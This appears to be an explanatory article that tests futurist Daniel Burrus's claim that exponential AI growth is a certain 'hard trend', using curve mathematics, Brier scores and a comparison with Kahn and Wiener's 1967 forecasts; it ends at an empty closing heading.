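# Is AI's growth a "hard trend"? Exponential claims about artificial intelligence and the record of technology forecasts

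## What it means to call AI's growth a hard trend and to call it exponential

Business futurists are speakers, authors and consultants who advise companies on how technology will change their markets. Some of them describe the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) as both certain and exponential. Daniel Burrus, the American futurist behind the term "hard trend", makes both claims. Burrus Research's *AI and the Future*, an undated page for business leaders, states that "AI's exponential growth is a Hard Trend". It leaves open only whether a business will take advantage of that growth.

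Calling growth a "hard trend" expresses confidence that it will happen, while calling it "exponential" describes the shape of its curve. Either claim can be true without the other. People now alive will certainly grow older, but their age increases linearly, by one year every year. An epidemic can grow exponentially for its first few weeks and then die out.

### Hard and soft trends

Burrus defines hard and soft trends most fully in Burrus Research's *Improve Planning by Separating Hard Trends from Soft Trends*. A hard trend is a projection from "measurable, tangible, and fully predictable facts, events, or objects", which makes it a future fact that nobody can change. A soft trend is a projection from statistics that only look like such facts. It might happen, and people can influence whether it does. Burrus concludes that a strategy based on hard trends carries low risk, and that soft trends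 show a company where it can still influence the outcome. The Journal of Accountancy has also introduced the term "hard trend" to its readers, defining it as a "predictable, future fact".

Burrus looks for hard trends in demographics, government regulation and technology. Burrus Research's *Hard Trends Are Easy to Find If You Know Where to Look* gives simple examples: American baby boomers are getting older, every industry will face more regulation, and technology will become more capable and more widespread, with nobody going back to crank-start cars.

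These certainties differ in kind. A person's age next year follows from their date of birth, and no decision can change it. The prediction that regulation will grow is a generalisation from past decades, and a legislature can interrupt that growth by repealing laws. Technology will keep improving only if companies keep paying for it and engineers keep finding improvements. A forecaster may have good reason to expect all three, but only ageing strictly meets the definition of a fact that nobody can change.

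The rule for sorting trends is also loose. Burrus Research's *Identifying Soft Trends for Future Foresight 2026* gives it as "If you have to think about it, it's a Soft Trend." The same page classes the rise of American health care costs as a soft trend, even though decades of data show steady increases. Burrus calls such data a "Hard Assumption", which makes a soft trend more likely but not certain. By that standard, a long record of growth in AI would support only a strong soft trend. Burrus Research's *How Future Technologies Are Creating Certainty Amid Disruption* (2026) classes agentic AI, software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, as a hard trend, partly because businesses are investing heavily in it. But businesses can change their minds about investing.

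### Direction, rate, timing and size

A claim about a trend can assert up to four things: direction (whether a quantity rises or falls), rate (how fast it does so), timing (when it reaches a stated level), and size (how large the change or its consequence will be).

"AI will be used more" is a nearly safe prediction, but it gives little information because it specifies only a direction. It would be correct whether use rose by 1% in ten years or a thousandfold. By contrast, "AI use will double every year" rules out almost every outcome. Use would have to reach 32 times its starting level after five years, so even a twentyfold rise, which most businesses would consider enormous, would prove the prediction wrong.

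Burrus's own examples of hard trends mostly specify only a direction. Burrus (2019), in *The Anticipatory Business Imperative*, expected that AI would "increasingly augment our thinking". Burrus Research's *Using Hard Trends to Predict the Future* lists the "continued rise of AI-driven processes", with no rate or date. For Burrus Research, a 2013 law that let American producers ship chicken to China for processing is a hard trend, while the number of producers who will do so is a soft one. In an April article on future technology, Burrus (2026) classes the continued advance of AI processing power as hard. The article classes as soft both the winning AI platform of 2030 and the speed at which a country regulates self-driving cars. Amounts, speeds and winners are usually soft in these examples. Calling *exponential* growth a hard trend departs from this pattern because it treats a rate as hard.

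The difference matters to anyone spending money. Burrus concedes that the path to self-driving cars for ordinary consumers is "longer than early projections suggested but directionally certain". A company that had bought a fleet based on those early projections could have lost a lot of money even though it was right about the direction.

Burrus Research estimates the timing of hard trends from "Three Digital Accelerators", the exponential advances in processing power, bandwidth and storage. Even if those advances stay exponential, the method must still get from cheaper computing to the year in which firms change how they work, which also depends on budgets, habits and laws. According to the April article, exponential technologies compress timelines "unpredictably", which is hard to reconcile with a definition of hard trends that requires full predictability.

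### Exponential growth

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in each period. The doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double, is then constant. With N0 for the starting value, T for the doubling time and t for the time elapsed, the value at time t is:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

When t equals T, the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled. When t equals 3T, it has doubled three times and is eight times its starting value.

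In everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast, but in mathematics exponential growth can be slow. A quantity that grows by 1% a year is growing exponentially, and it takes about 70 years to double. At 41% a year, it doubles in two years. Without a doubling time, the word "exponential" therefore gives almost no information about the rate of growth.

Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives:

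log2 N(t) = log2 N0 + t/T

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. Plotting the quantity on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis also gives a straight line. Equal distances on such an axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 500 to 1,000. A quantity that doubles every year therefore rises by the same distance each year, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. An analyst can start checking a claim of exponential growth by plotting the data this way and looking for a straight line. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

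### Curves that level off and curves that speed up

Few quantities can double for long. A logistic curve, or S-curve, describes growth towards a ceiling. If K is the ceiling, one way to write it is:

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

While N is small compared with K, this curve is almost identical to the exponential curve with the same N0 and T. Later the growth slows. The curve reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling, and growth per period then starts to fall.

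Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way but follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the gap is 3%, small enough for ordinary measurement error to hide. An analyst with only those five years of data cannot tell which curve produced them. A better statistical method would not help much, because the early figures contain almost no information about the ceiling. By year 10 the exponential curve is twice as high as the curve with a ceiling. The inflection point comes just before that, when the quantity has already grown about 500-fold. Even a much higher ceiling of 10,000 delays the inflection point by only a little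 over three years.

Business writers tend to use "inflection point" for the moment when growth takes off. Burrus Research argues that generative AI is a hard trend because "We've passed the point of inflection", and then predicts even greater acceleration over the next 24 months. These two statements contradict each other on a logistic curve, where each period after the inflection point adds less than the one before.

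Growth can also be superexponential, which means that the doubling time keeps getting shorter and the line on a logarithmic scale bends upwards. Suppose a quantity again starts at 1, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so that the first takes one year, the second 0.9 years and the third 0.81. After five years the quantity is about 96, three times the 32 it would reach if it doubled every year. The doubling times never add up to more than ten years, so the curve goes to infinity at year 10. Real growth would have to stop following the curve before then. Some superexponential curves have no such end date, because their doubling times shrink more slowly.

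*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) famously fitted a curve to estimates of past world population, and the curve went to infinity on 13 November 2026. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the implied doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The mathematician Sarah Hart explains the reasoning in *News just in* (Hart, 2026). Bacteria in a dish grow exponentially, but people have the advantage of being able to think. If a larger population finds more ways to support itself, its growth rate rises with its size. Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research have the same structure.

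The population curve's projections stayed relatively accurate until around 1993, the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Shendruk notes that population growth had peaked in the 1960s, so the curve kept producing passable figures for more than two decades after growth began to slow. When the predicted date arrived, the population was a little over 8 billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the prediction failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

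Some of Burrus's wording, taken literally, describes a superexponential curve. The list printed in KWN Magazine (2018) describes all 20 of its trends as growing at an "increasingly exponential rate". Burrus (2025), in *Embrace Tomorrow's Certainties*, expects the use of generative AI to "grow at beyond exponential levels". In Coruzant Technologies' *Daniel Burrus Podcast Transcript*, he applies nearly the same phrase to generative and agentic AI together. He probably means "very fast". Growth is "beyond exponential" in the mathematical sense only if the doubling time of some named quantity is shrinking, and an analyst needs at least three measurements to check that, enough to compare two successive growth rates. The 2025 entry on generative AI has no unit, starting figure or doubling time, so an analyst can't make that comparison.

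### What is growing

"AI" is not itself a quantity, and the sentence "AI is growing" can refer to at least five kinds of thing:

- Inputs are what developers put into building and running AI systems, such as computing power, data, electricity, researchers and money.
- Capability is what the systems can do. Researchers measure it by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, or by the length of the tasks that a system can complete, as in the time-horizon curve of the research organisation METR.
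- Price is the cost of a given level of performance.
- Use is the number of people or companies that work with AI, or the amount of work they give it.
- Economic effect is the change in output, productivity, employment or profit that follows.

Futurists often treat these as the same thing. Jim Carroll's *The Exponentially of AI* groups faster chips, falling training costs, more data and more research under one heading, which mixes inputs with a price. Burrus's pages mix even more. In Burrus's April article, the hard trend is processing power, an input. For Burrus Research, it is AI systems that "continue advancing exponentially", which sounds like capability. On the 2026 page about certainty, it is adoption, which is about use. The entry on generative AI in Burrus's 2025 list also mentions a "productivity revolution", an economic effect.

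Evidence about one of these quantities does not transfer to the others, partly because they cannot all follow the same curve. The share of companies that use AI cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually level off. A benchmark with a maximum score of 100% has the same limit, although researchers can replace it with a harder one. An exponential price trend normally means that the price halves at regular intervals. One quantity can also depend on another without growing in proportion to it. If every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points to a test score, then exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in the score. And a large gain in capability may do little for output if few companies use it, or if they use it for tasks that were not limiting their output.

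### How forecasters keep score

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies a quantity, a threshold, a date, and an agreed source of data. *Predictions for the Future* (Burrus, 2026) partly does this by giving a period and a probability rating for each of its ten predictions. Nine of the ratings are "High" and one is "Medium". The first prediction is that AI will become core business infrastructure by 2030 and work the way electricity does today. A reader in 2030 will not know which figure would make that true, or whether "High" meant 70% or 99%. Probability ratings are also odd for predictions that the article claims rest on future certainties.

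The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of a forecaster's scorable predictions that came true on time. Forecasters can inflate it with safe predictions, since a list of statements like "phones will do more" can reach 100%. A low hit rate on bold, specific predictions may reflect more skill than a high one on safe predictions. The hit rate also depends on who decides which predictions were scorable.

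Probability scores deal with part of this because forecasters have to give a number. The most common is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each yes-or-no question, the scorer takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. The score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A futurist who declares every prediction certain and is right 80% of the time scores 0 on each success and 1 on each failure, for an average of 0.20. A colleague who makes the same predictions but says "80%" every time gets 0.16. Both know equally much about the future, but the futurist's score is worse because of the claim of certainty.

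Scorers compare forecasts of quantities with simple baselines. A no-change forecast assumes that the quantity stays where it is, and trend extrapolation assumes that it keeps changing at its past rate. A futurist whose forecasts are no more accurate than these baselines has added nothing to them.

Which baseline is harder to beat depends on the lead time, or how far ahead the forecast looks. On the logistic curve from the table, the quantity is 31 at year 5 and seems to be doubling every year. From there, the no-change forecast for year 10 is 31 and the extrapolated one is about 990. The true value is 506, so extrapolation is too high by a factor of two and no-change is too low by a factor of 16. For year 15, extrapolation gives almost 32,000 against a true value of 970, which is too high by a factor of 33. The no-change forecast is too low by a factor of 31, so it is slightly better at that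 lead time.

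## Daniel Burrus's lists of certain trends

Burrus has published forecasts for about four decades, so other people can check his past claims of certainty. He taught science in the 1970s, ran several small businesses, and founded Burrus Research in 1983. Burrus Research says he has written seven books and given more than 3,500 keynote speeches, and it lists Microsoft, Google and Lockheed Martin among his clients.

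### Three books and a yearly list

Burrus taught the lessons of his first widely read book, *Technotrends* (1993), through a story. According to Kirkus Reviews, seven fictional characters meet for after-dinner card games and solve their business problems by combining 30 "rules" cards with 24 cards that each stand for a technology. A farmer decides to use her unprofitable cows for pharmaceutical research, and a landscaper specialises in anti-noise technology.

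*Technologies / Tools* (2006), a set of teaching slides from Iowa State University, lists all 24 technologies. Digital cellular telephones, flat-panel displays and digital imaging became ordinary products, and neural networks now underlie most AI. Advanced compact disks lost out to streaming, and diamond thin films remained a specialist material.

Burrus's next book, *Flash Foresight* (Burrus and Mann, 2011), turned from particular technologies to a way of thinking and offered seven principles for transforming a business. According to Publishers Weekly, the title refers to a burst of insight about the future that opens up a new way of doing something, and Burrus argues that people can develop this ability systematically. *The Anticipatory Organization* (2017) applied the approach to whole companies. Burrus regards agility as merely reacting quickly, and wants firms to act before a change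 arrives.

The yearly list of hard trends comes out of the same method, which Burrus Research's *Top 25 Future Technology Trends Shaping 2027 and Beyond* breaks into five steps:

1. Look for changes that can already be measured, for example in computing power, the law or the population.
2. Sort these changes into hard and soft trends, and keep only the hard ones.
3. Group related shifts into trends that matter to business leaders.
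4. Identify the opportunities in each trend and the problems that leaders can solve in advance.
5. Update the list every year.

The second step contains all the forecasting, and its only test is whether a trend meets the definition of a hard trend. No step requires Burrus to choose a measure or a date, or to review the previous year's list. The fifth step is also odd, because a future certainty should not need revising as conditions change, though it is sensible to revise an ordinary forecast.

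In the 2025 edition, Burrus adds that a technology must already be mature enough to drive exponential growth to make the list. Choosing fast-growing technologies and forecasting that they will keep growing is trend extrapolation, which can work well but does not produce certainty.

### The 20 technologies of 1983

In *Daniel Burrus' Top Technology Hard Trends Shaping 2024... and Beyond*, Burrus (2024) calls himself the "first and only futurist" to have accurately identified, in 1983, the 20 core technologies that would drive change for decades. His examples are AI, distributed computing, nanotechnology, genetic engineering, lasers and fibre optics.

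No copy of this list from 1983 is readily available online. The earliest version that is easy to find dates from 1993 and appears in the slides from Iowa State University, which reproduce 20 core technologies from *Technotrends*. AI is eighth, between distributed computing and lasers. The list also includes microwaves, superconductors and high-tech ceramics. It does not include nanotechnology by that name, and the closest entries are "micromechanics" and "molecular designing", so either the list changed between 1983 and 1993 or Burrus later updated its vocabulary.

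Burrus's *It Was 20 Years Ago Today* reprints several items from the first issue of his newsletter, which appeared in 1985. They cover a one-megabit computer chip, player-piano music on floppy disks and a university that taught by satellite. All are news reports, and none lists 20 technologies. Burrus published other material in the mid-1980s, so a printed copy of the list may still exist.

The dates given for his other early predictions need some care. Elon University's database of old predictions about the internet includes one from Burrus's company website, dated 1 January 1990, that the hottest jobs in five years' time had not been invented yet "(Web developers)". Tim Berners-Lee did not build the first version of the World Wide Web until later that year, so someone must have added the words in brackets afterwards, turning a vague remark about the job market into a precise forecast.

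Even a genuine list from 1983 would show only that Burrus correctly identified 20 technologies that would matter, without indicating when or how much. To show that he was the "only" futurist to do this, someone would have to compare his list with his contemporaries' lists.

### Waiting for electronic agents

One of Burrus's long-running forecasts, about electronic agents (software assistants that act on a person's behalf), did have dates. Elon University's *[We predict] the growth of electronic agents by the late 1990s* dates that prediction to 1990. Elon University's *Accurate Technology Predictions* includes the forecast that "ultra-intelligent electronic agents" would be mainstream by 2005. That page does not name the forecaster, but it has the same title as Burrus's own list of predictions, and he still uses the quoted phrase.

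That date had passed by the time Computerworld published *Future shock* (2006), in which Burrus described an agent that would direct its owner to an airport parking space, turn the gym television to whatever the owner wanted to watch, and track calories through wireless sensors. "This is for sure, guaranteed," he told the magazine, but this time he gave no date. In the 2026 list, he wrote that advances in AI were "enabling the emergence" of ultra-intelligent agents.

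AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so Burrus was right about the direction. He suggested in 2006 that the provider might be a company that did not exist yet, and OpenAI was founded in 2015. But if the 2005 forecast was his, it was about two decades too early.

### How the lists changed from 2024 to 2027

Burrus presents every entry on his lists as a certainty. In the 2024 introduction he encourages readers to place their bets "where the future is certain". Several entries were technologies that were fashionable at the time, including the metaverse, a shared virtual world that people usually enter through a headset; non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain records of who owns a particular item, often a digital picture; Web 3, a proposed version of the internet that would run on blockchains and give large platforms less power; and green hydrogen, which is made with renewable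 electricity.

The table tracks these entries and a few others across four editions. The 2027 column is based on Burrus Research's public summaries, which are shorter than the full reports.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Use grows at "beyond exponential levels" | Same rate, plus a "productivity revolution" | Same rate; agentic AI gets its own entry | A daily tool for every role; no growth rate |
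| Metaverse | Part of two entries | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| NFTs and Web 3 | Both growing | Both growing | Both growing | Web 3 stays; NFTs gone |
| 3D printing | "Moving" from evolution to revolution | "Shifting" to revolution | "Have shifted" to revolution | "Next-generation" printing |
| Green hydrogen | Will "rapidly increase" | Still listed | Still listed | Gone |
| Electric vehicles | Growing rapidly | Still listed | Still listed | Gone |
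| Connected devices | "Well over 90 billion" | "Billions" | "Billions" | No number |

Burrus dropped the metaverse from his list after one year but kept most of the sentence that mentioned it. In 2024, 2025 and 2026 he wrote that virtual reality, augmented reality and digital twins (virtual copies of real objects) *will* move from rapid evolution to a revolutionary level of use. Because he put the change in the future each year, the forecast never reached a date when it could be checked.

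Burrus made a more careful and better forecast about virtual reality in his 2018 list, in *Know What's Next*, than he did in 2024. He expected it to grow more slowly than augmented reality because its software takes longer to design and users have to shut out the real world. In the same list, he promised that people would "soon" wear ordinary-looking glasses that overlay data on what they see. In his 2024 list, he again wrote that such glasses were coming "soon". Meta began selling Ray-Ban glasses with a built-in display in 2025, seven years after his first prediction.

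The wording of Burrus's 3D printing entry changed from "moving" to "shifting" to "have shifted", suggesting that the predicted change had happened. But his claim about Amazon and FedEx became weaker. In 2024 he wrote that companies such as these *will* increasingly offer 3D printing as a service, and that others would if they didn't. By 2026 he described the two companies only as "poised" to offer it.

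The public summary of the 2027 list does not explain any of the removals. Dropping an entry that no longer looks important is reasonable, but when a supposed certainty disappears, readers need to know whether it came true or turned out not to be certain.

Burrus does label one development in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 lists as soft: the spread of disinformation and the resulting loss of trust. His reason is that people can act to change it. But people can also decide how much to spend on headsets, hydrogen plants or AI software.

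### Eight entries from 2024 compared with the figures

Burrus did not specify how to measure his entries, so anyone scoring them has to choose measures. The table below uses cloud and battery figures reported by Burrus Research, along with OpenAI's counts of ChatGPT users. The figures for electric cars and hydrogen come from the International Energy Agency, except the 2025 car total, which comes from industry counts. Headset shipments come from Counterpoint Research, NFT trading from DappRadar, and 3D printing revenue from the *Wohlers Report*, an annual survey of that industry.

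| Claim in the 2024 list | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Use of generative AI will grow at "beyond exponential levels" | Weekly users of ChatGPT | 100 million in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025. Right direction; doubling times did not keep shrinking |
| Rapid adoption of cloud platforms | Revenue of Amazon's cloud business | $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% in a year. Right |
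| Energy storage will grow rapidly | US battery installations | 18.9 gigawatt-hours in the second quarter of 2026, up 17% in a year. Right |
| Electric vehicles will grow rapidly | Electric cars sold worldwide | About 14 million in 2023, 17 million in 2024 and more than 20 million in 2025. Right |
| Green hydrogen will "rapidly increase" | Output of all low-emission hydrogen | Up about 10% in 2024, to less than 1% of all hydrogen. Right direction, but slow |
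| The metaverse will drive accelerated growth in the near future | Shipments of virtual reality headsets | Down 12% in 2024, the third yearly fall in a row. Wrong |
| NFTs will continue to grow | Value of NFT trading | Down 19% in 2024. Wrong |
| 3D printing is moving from evolution to "revolution" | Revenue of the 3D printing industry | Up about 9% in 2024. Right direction, but no revolution |

Six of the eight trends moved in the direction Burrus forecast, and three of those also grew about as fast as he suggested. At its 2024 growth rate, the 3D printing industry would take about eight years to double. In the overview of the 2024 list, Burrus described the growth of electric cars as "accelerating", but sales growth slowed from about 35% in 2023 to about 25% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

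The AI entry did far better than most. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled three times in less than two years, with the doublings taking about ten, six and eight months. The third doubling was slower than the second, so the growth was not "beyond exponential". Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud AI service, grew nearly sevenfold, according to the Amazon results that Burrus Research cites.

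If "certain" means a probability of 100%, Burrus's Brier score on direction is 0.25, because two of the eight forecasts failed. That is no better than answering 50% every time. If the forecasts also had to be right about speed, five would fail and the score would be 0.63. But these eight are not a fair sample of the full list. The metaverse and NFTs are among them partly because they looked doubtful, while many of the other entries on the list could hardly fail. One opens with the forecast that "cybersecurity problems will increase". It is more telling that Burrus gave AI and NFTs the same label, which left a reader who trusted it with no way to tell them apart.

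His count of connected devices was already wrong when he published it. In the 2018 list, he forecast "well over 50 billion" connected things by 2020, but the research firm IoT Analytics counted about 12 billion that year. In the 2024 list, he put the current number at well over 90 billion, when the firm's count was below 17 billion. Burrus may have included simple tags and sensors that the firm leaves out, but he gave no definition.

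### How Burrus scores himself

The page for the 2027 list has a section on hard trends from 2026 that "played out". Burrus Research sensibly begins it by saying that "a forecast is only useful if it proves true", then presents three of that year's 25 trends, each with one piece of supporting evidence.

Amazon's cloud revenue is good evidence that demand for AI computing grew. The battery figure is good evidence for only part of Burrus's 2026 sustainability forecast, which covered energy storage, microgrids, renewable energy, sustainable fuels, green hydrogen and electric vehicles. Burrus Research acknowledges that the figure supports the storage "component", and it does not score the others.

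The third piece of evidence is much weaker. Doctors at Johns Hopkins simulated treatments on digital replicas of patients' hearts before operating on the real ones. All ten patients in the trial were free of dangerous heart rhythms more than a year later. The result is promising, and Burrus Research notes that larger trials are needed, but ten patients cannot show that virtual reality, augmented reality, mixed reality and digital twins reached the "revolutionary level of application" that was forecast. The doctors must also have treated all ten patients before mid-November 2025, before the forecast year began, because Burrus Research last updated the page on 16 November 2026.

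A hit rate is meaningless if the successes are chosen afterwards, because any forecaster who leaves out the failures would score 100%. If the three examples really are successes, the hit rate for the full list of 25 could be anything from 12% to 100%.

Finding three successes also doesn't take much skill. If each of 25 independent forecasts has only a 20% chance of coming true, at least three will come true about 90% of the time. Successes are even easier to find when entries have several parts. If an entry has seven parts, each with an independent 20% chance, at least one will come true 79% of the time, and the forecaster can then present that part as support for the whole entry.

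A fair score would require Burrus to choose a measure and a threshold for every entry when he publishes the list, and to report on all 25 a year later. He has shown little sign of doing this so far. A podcast announcement from the University of Wisconsin–Oshkosh, where Burrus studied, says he will reveal which of his 2025 predictions "came true" and what "accelerated faster than expected", but does not mention any that failed.

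### Does regulation always increase?

Burrus also applies the idea of a hard trend outside technology. Burrus Research says there will be more government regulation, "regardless of the industry or organization".

American airlines are an old counterexample. The Civil Aeronautics Board used to control their fares and routes. Congress began removing those controls in 1978, and the agency closed at the end of 1984. Safety rules remained, so whether the industry faced more or less regulation depended on the kind of regulation.

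The federal government has recently tried to cut regulation much more broadly. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. The Federal Register, in which the government publishes its rules and notices, shrank from a record of more than 100,000 pages in 2024 to little more than 60,000 in 2025. It also shrank sharply in 2017, the first year of Trump's first term. Page counts are a crude measure of regulation, partly because repealing a rule also takes pages.

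After 2017 the count rose again, reaching its record in 2024. Burrus therefore has a reasonable case over several decades, but he asks readers to use his lists to plan for the next five years. One election can bring deregulation that lasts most of that time, so regulation fits his own definition of a soft trend.

Dates set in law can also change. Burrus Research classes AI governance as a hard trend because of regulation, and notes that the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, apply from 2 December 2027. When the EU adopted the law in 2024, most of those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers later postponed them by 16 months.

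### Where the method helps

The method does direct planners towards slow, visible changes that are easy to neglect. A manufacturer can count how many of its skilled workers will reach retirement age in the next ten years. A bank can find out which of its systems use encryption that a future quantum computer could break. The US standards agency NIST published its first three standards for replacing that encryption in August 2024 and urged organisations to begin switching, since the work takes years. Burrus Research calls this one of the clearest hard trends on the 2027 list. It is uncertain when such a computer will exist, but a bank has good reason to start anyway.

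Some of the practical advice also protects readers from the overconfident forecasts. Burrus Research suggests picking the three to five trends that affect a company most and running small tests, such as a trial of one AI agent, so the company loses little if the technology takes ten years longer than expected. This advice is hard to reconcile with the 2025 list, in which Burrus writes that hard trends offer the certainty needed for "bold, low-risk actions". A company that acted boldly on the metaverse in 2024 would have taken a large risk.

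Burrus also correctly identified several important trends before they were obvious to most businesses. The 2018 list included home batteries and video calls, and named Zoom two years before the pandemic made it widely known. AI was among his 20 core technologies in 1993 and in first place by 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT.

A manager who began to learn about AI after reading the 2018 list would have been well prepared, but the entry gave less guidance on which uses of AI to prepare for. Burrus wrote about machine learning, voice assistants, robots and self-driving vehicles, citing Google's DeepMind and IBM's Watson as examples. He did not mention software that writes text or code, the form in which most office workers came to use AI.

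## The Year 2000: a hundred innovations forecast in 1967

Burrus's early forecasts are hard to find in their original form, and he chooses which of his recent ones to score. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a policy research centre near New York, published a list of 100 technical innovations they expected by the year 2000. Their forecasts are easier to assess because the full list is still available, every item has the same deadline, and a panel that had no part in writing the list later graded all 100.

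### A list for a commission

Kahn made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND, the US Air Force's research organisation, and co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. The institute's clients included the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense, according to Time's *The Shape of Tomorrow*, a review of the book that contained the list.

In 1965, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences created a thirty-member Commission on the Year 2000, chaired by the sociologist Daniel Bell. The commission wanted a list of likely developments as a starting point for discussing policy, and asked Kahn, one of its members, to compile it. He and Wiener published the list in *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 special issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus*, and in their book *The Year 2000*.

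Like Burrus, they started from trends they thought were very likely to continue, in their case until at least 2000. Their 13 long-running trends included population growth, urbanisation and the accumulation of scientific knowledge. But they were more careful than Burrus about drawing conclusions from them. In the book they warned that a "surprise-free" projection, which continues current trends without any great upheaval, could be more probable than any other single future and still have less than a 1% chance of coming true.

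Kahn and Wiener were much more confident about the technologies, writing in the journal that innovation in all 100 areas would "almost certainly occur". The list includes home computers and pocket phones, but also programmed dreams, undersea colonies and artificial moons to light large areas at night. They included the last 50 items partly to show that such a list "can be produced fairly easily".

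### Fewer than half came true

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds to grade the list. Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes the procedure in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). Each expert independently graded every forecast from 1 to 5: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for a wrong one, and 5 for one that made the expert wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

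This rule can produce odd results. If seven experts scored a forecast 2 and one scored it 3, it would fail with an average of 2.125. A forecast with four 1s and four 3s would pass with an average of exactly 2, even though half the panel thought it had not happened.

By this standard, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. The panel's highest and lowest grades went to these eight:

| Highest-rated | Lowest-rated |
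|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for digging, mining and generating power |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers, from cutting to communication | Human hibernation for hours or days |

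Albright then divided the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than about 50%. The other fields included transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace and agriculture, according to Bell Labs' abstract of the study (2002).

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote in the book that they were inclined to accept 90–95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker than a 90–95% hit rate, but finds evidence against this in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which implies probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have thought the forecasts on the main list were more than 83% likely.

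If Kahn and Wiener had given every forecast on the main list a probability of 92.5%, their 45% hit rate would have given them a Brier score of 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. In computers and communication alone, where their hit rate was 80%, the same probability would have scored about 0.18. It would still have been overconfident, but more accurate than always answering 50%.

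### Why computing was easier to forecast

Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computers and communication equipment had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper. Greater capability made more complex applications possible, while lower costs made it cheaper to experiment and allowed more people to learn the technology and contribute to it. Their contributions kept the trend going. Albright advises forecasters to look for other technologies with the same pattern.

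The gap in accuracy between the computing forecasts and those in other fields is the best historical support for treating progress in computing as a hard trend. Kahn and Wiener wrote their forecasts 33 years ahead, and the same panel graded every field, so hindsight or more lenient grading of computing can't easily explain the gap. Burrus also recommends starting from a measurable trend.

But Albright arrived at this explanation only after seeing the grades, and other fields also had visible trends in 1967. Airliners had been getting faster for decades, and Kahn and Wiener listed giant supersonic jets. In 2000 almost all passengers still flew at about the speed of a 1967 jet. The economist John Kay argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who had extrapolated past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and that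 electronics was the one area where they would have expected too little. Besides a visible trend, then, a forecaster needs a reason to think it will last.

Kahn and Wiener may not deserve much credit for their successful computing forecasts either. Schnaars and Carvalho (2004), in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, studied views of computers published from the mid-1940s to 1964 and concluded that experts' failure to foresee how the machines would change people's lives was limited to the years before 1950. Some of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts may have been conventional wisdom by 1967, which would strengthen the case that the direction of computing was predictable.

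### What the list leaves out

Kahn and Wiener forecast what would become possible or common, and such forecasts provide very little evidence about growth rates. If computing power per dollar had doubled every three years from 1967 to 2000, it would have risen about 2,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have raised it about 93,000-fold. "Pervasive business use of computers" would probably have come true in both cases, so an analyst cannot infer from its success which rate was right, or even whether growth was exponential. Only two of the 100 items include a price: a small television for less than $20, and copying for less than one cent a page.

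In Daedalus, Bell forecast a national computer network that would let people look up information and order goods from home, an impressive description of the internet. He also gave a size, expecting "tens of thousands of terminals" in homes and offices. By 2000 more than 40 million American households had internet access, so his estimate was too low by a factor of at least 400.

The oceanographer Roger Revelle, another member of the commission, extrapolated statistical trends to predict that the air in 2000 would contain about 25% more carbon dioxide than in 1900. The forecast was accurate. The concentration rose by 25%, from about 296 to 370 parts per million. Revelle was much less certain about the effect on the climate, where he thought the warming might be a few tenths of a degree or as much as three or four degrees.

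A forecast can also be right about a technology but wrong about when it will arrive. One item on Kahn and Wiener's list predicted widespread use of computers for translation, teaching, medical diagnosis and, "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator". Few people in 2000 would have described their computer that way, but the phrase fits the AI models of 2026 well. A company that had planned for such a collaborator by 2000 would have been more than two decades early.

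### Whether and when

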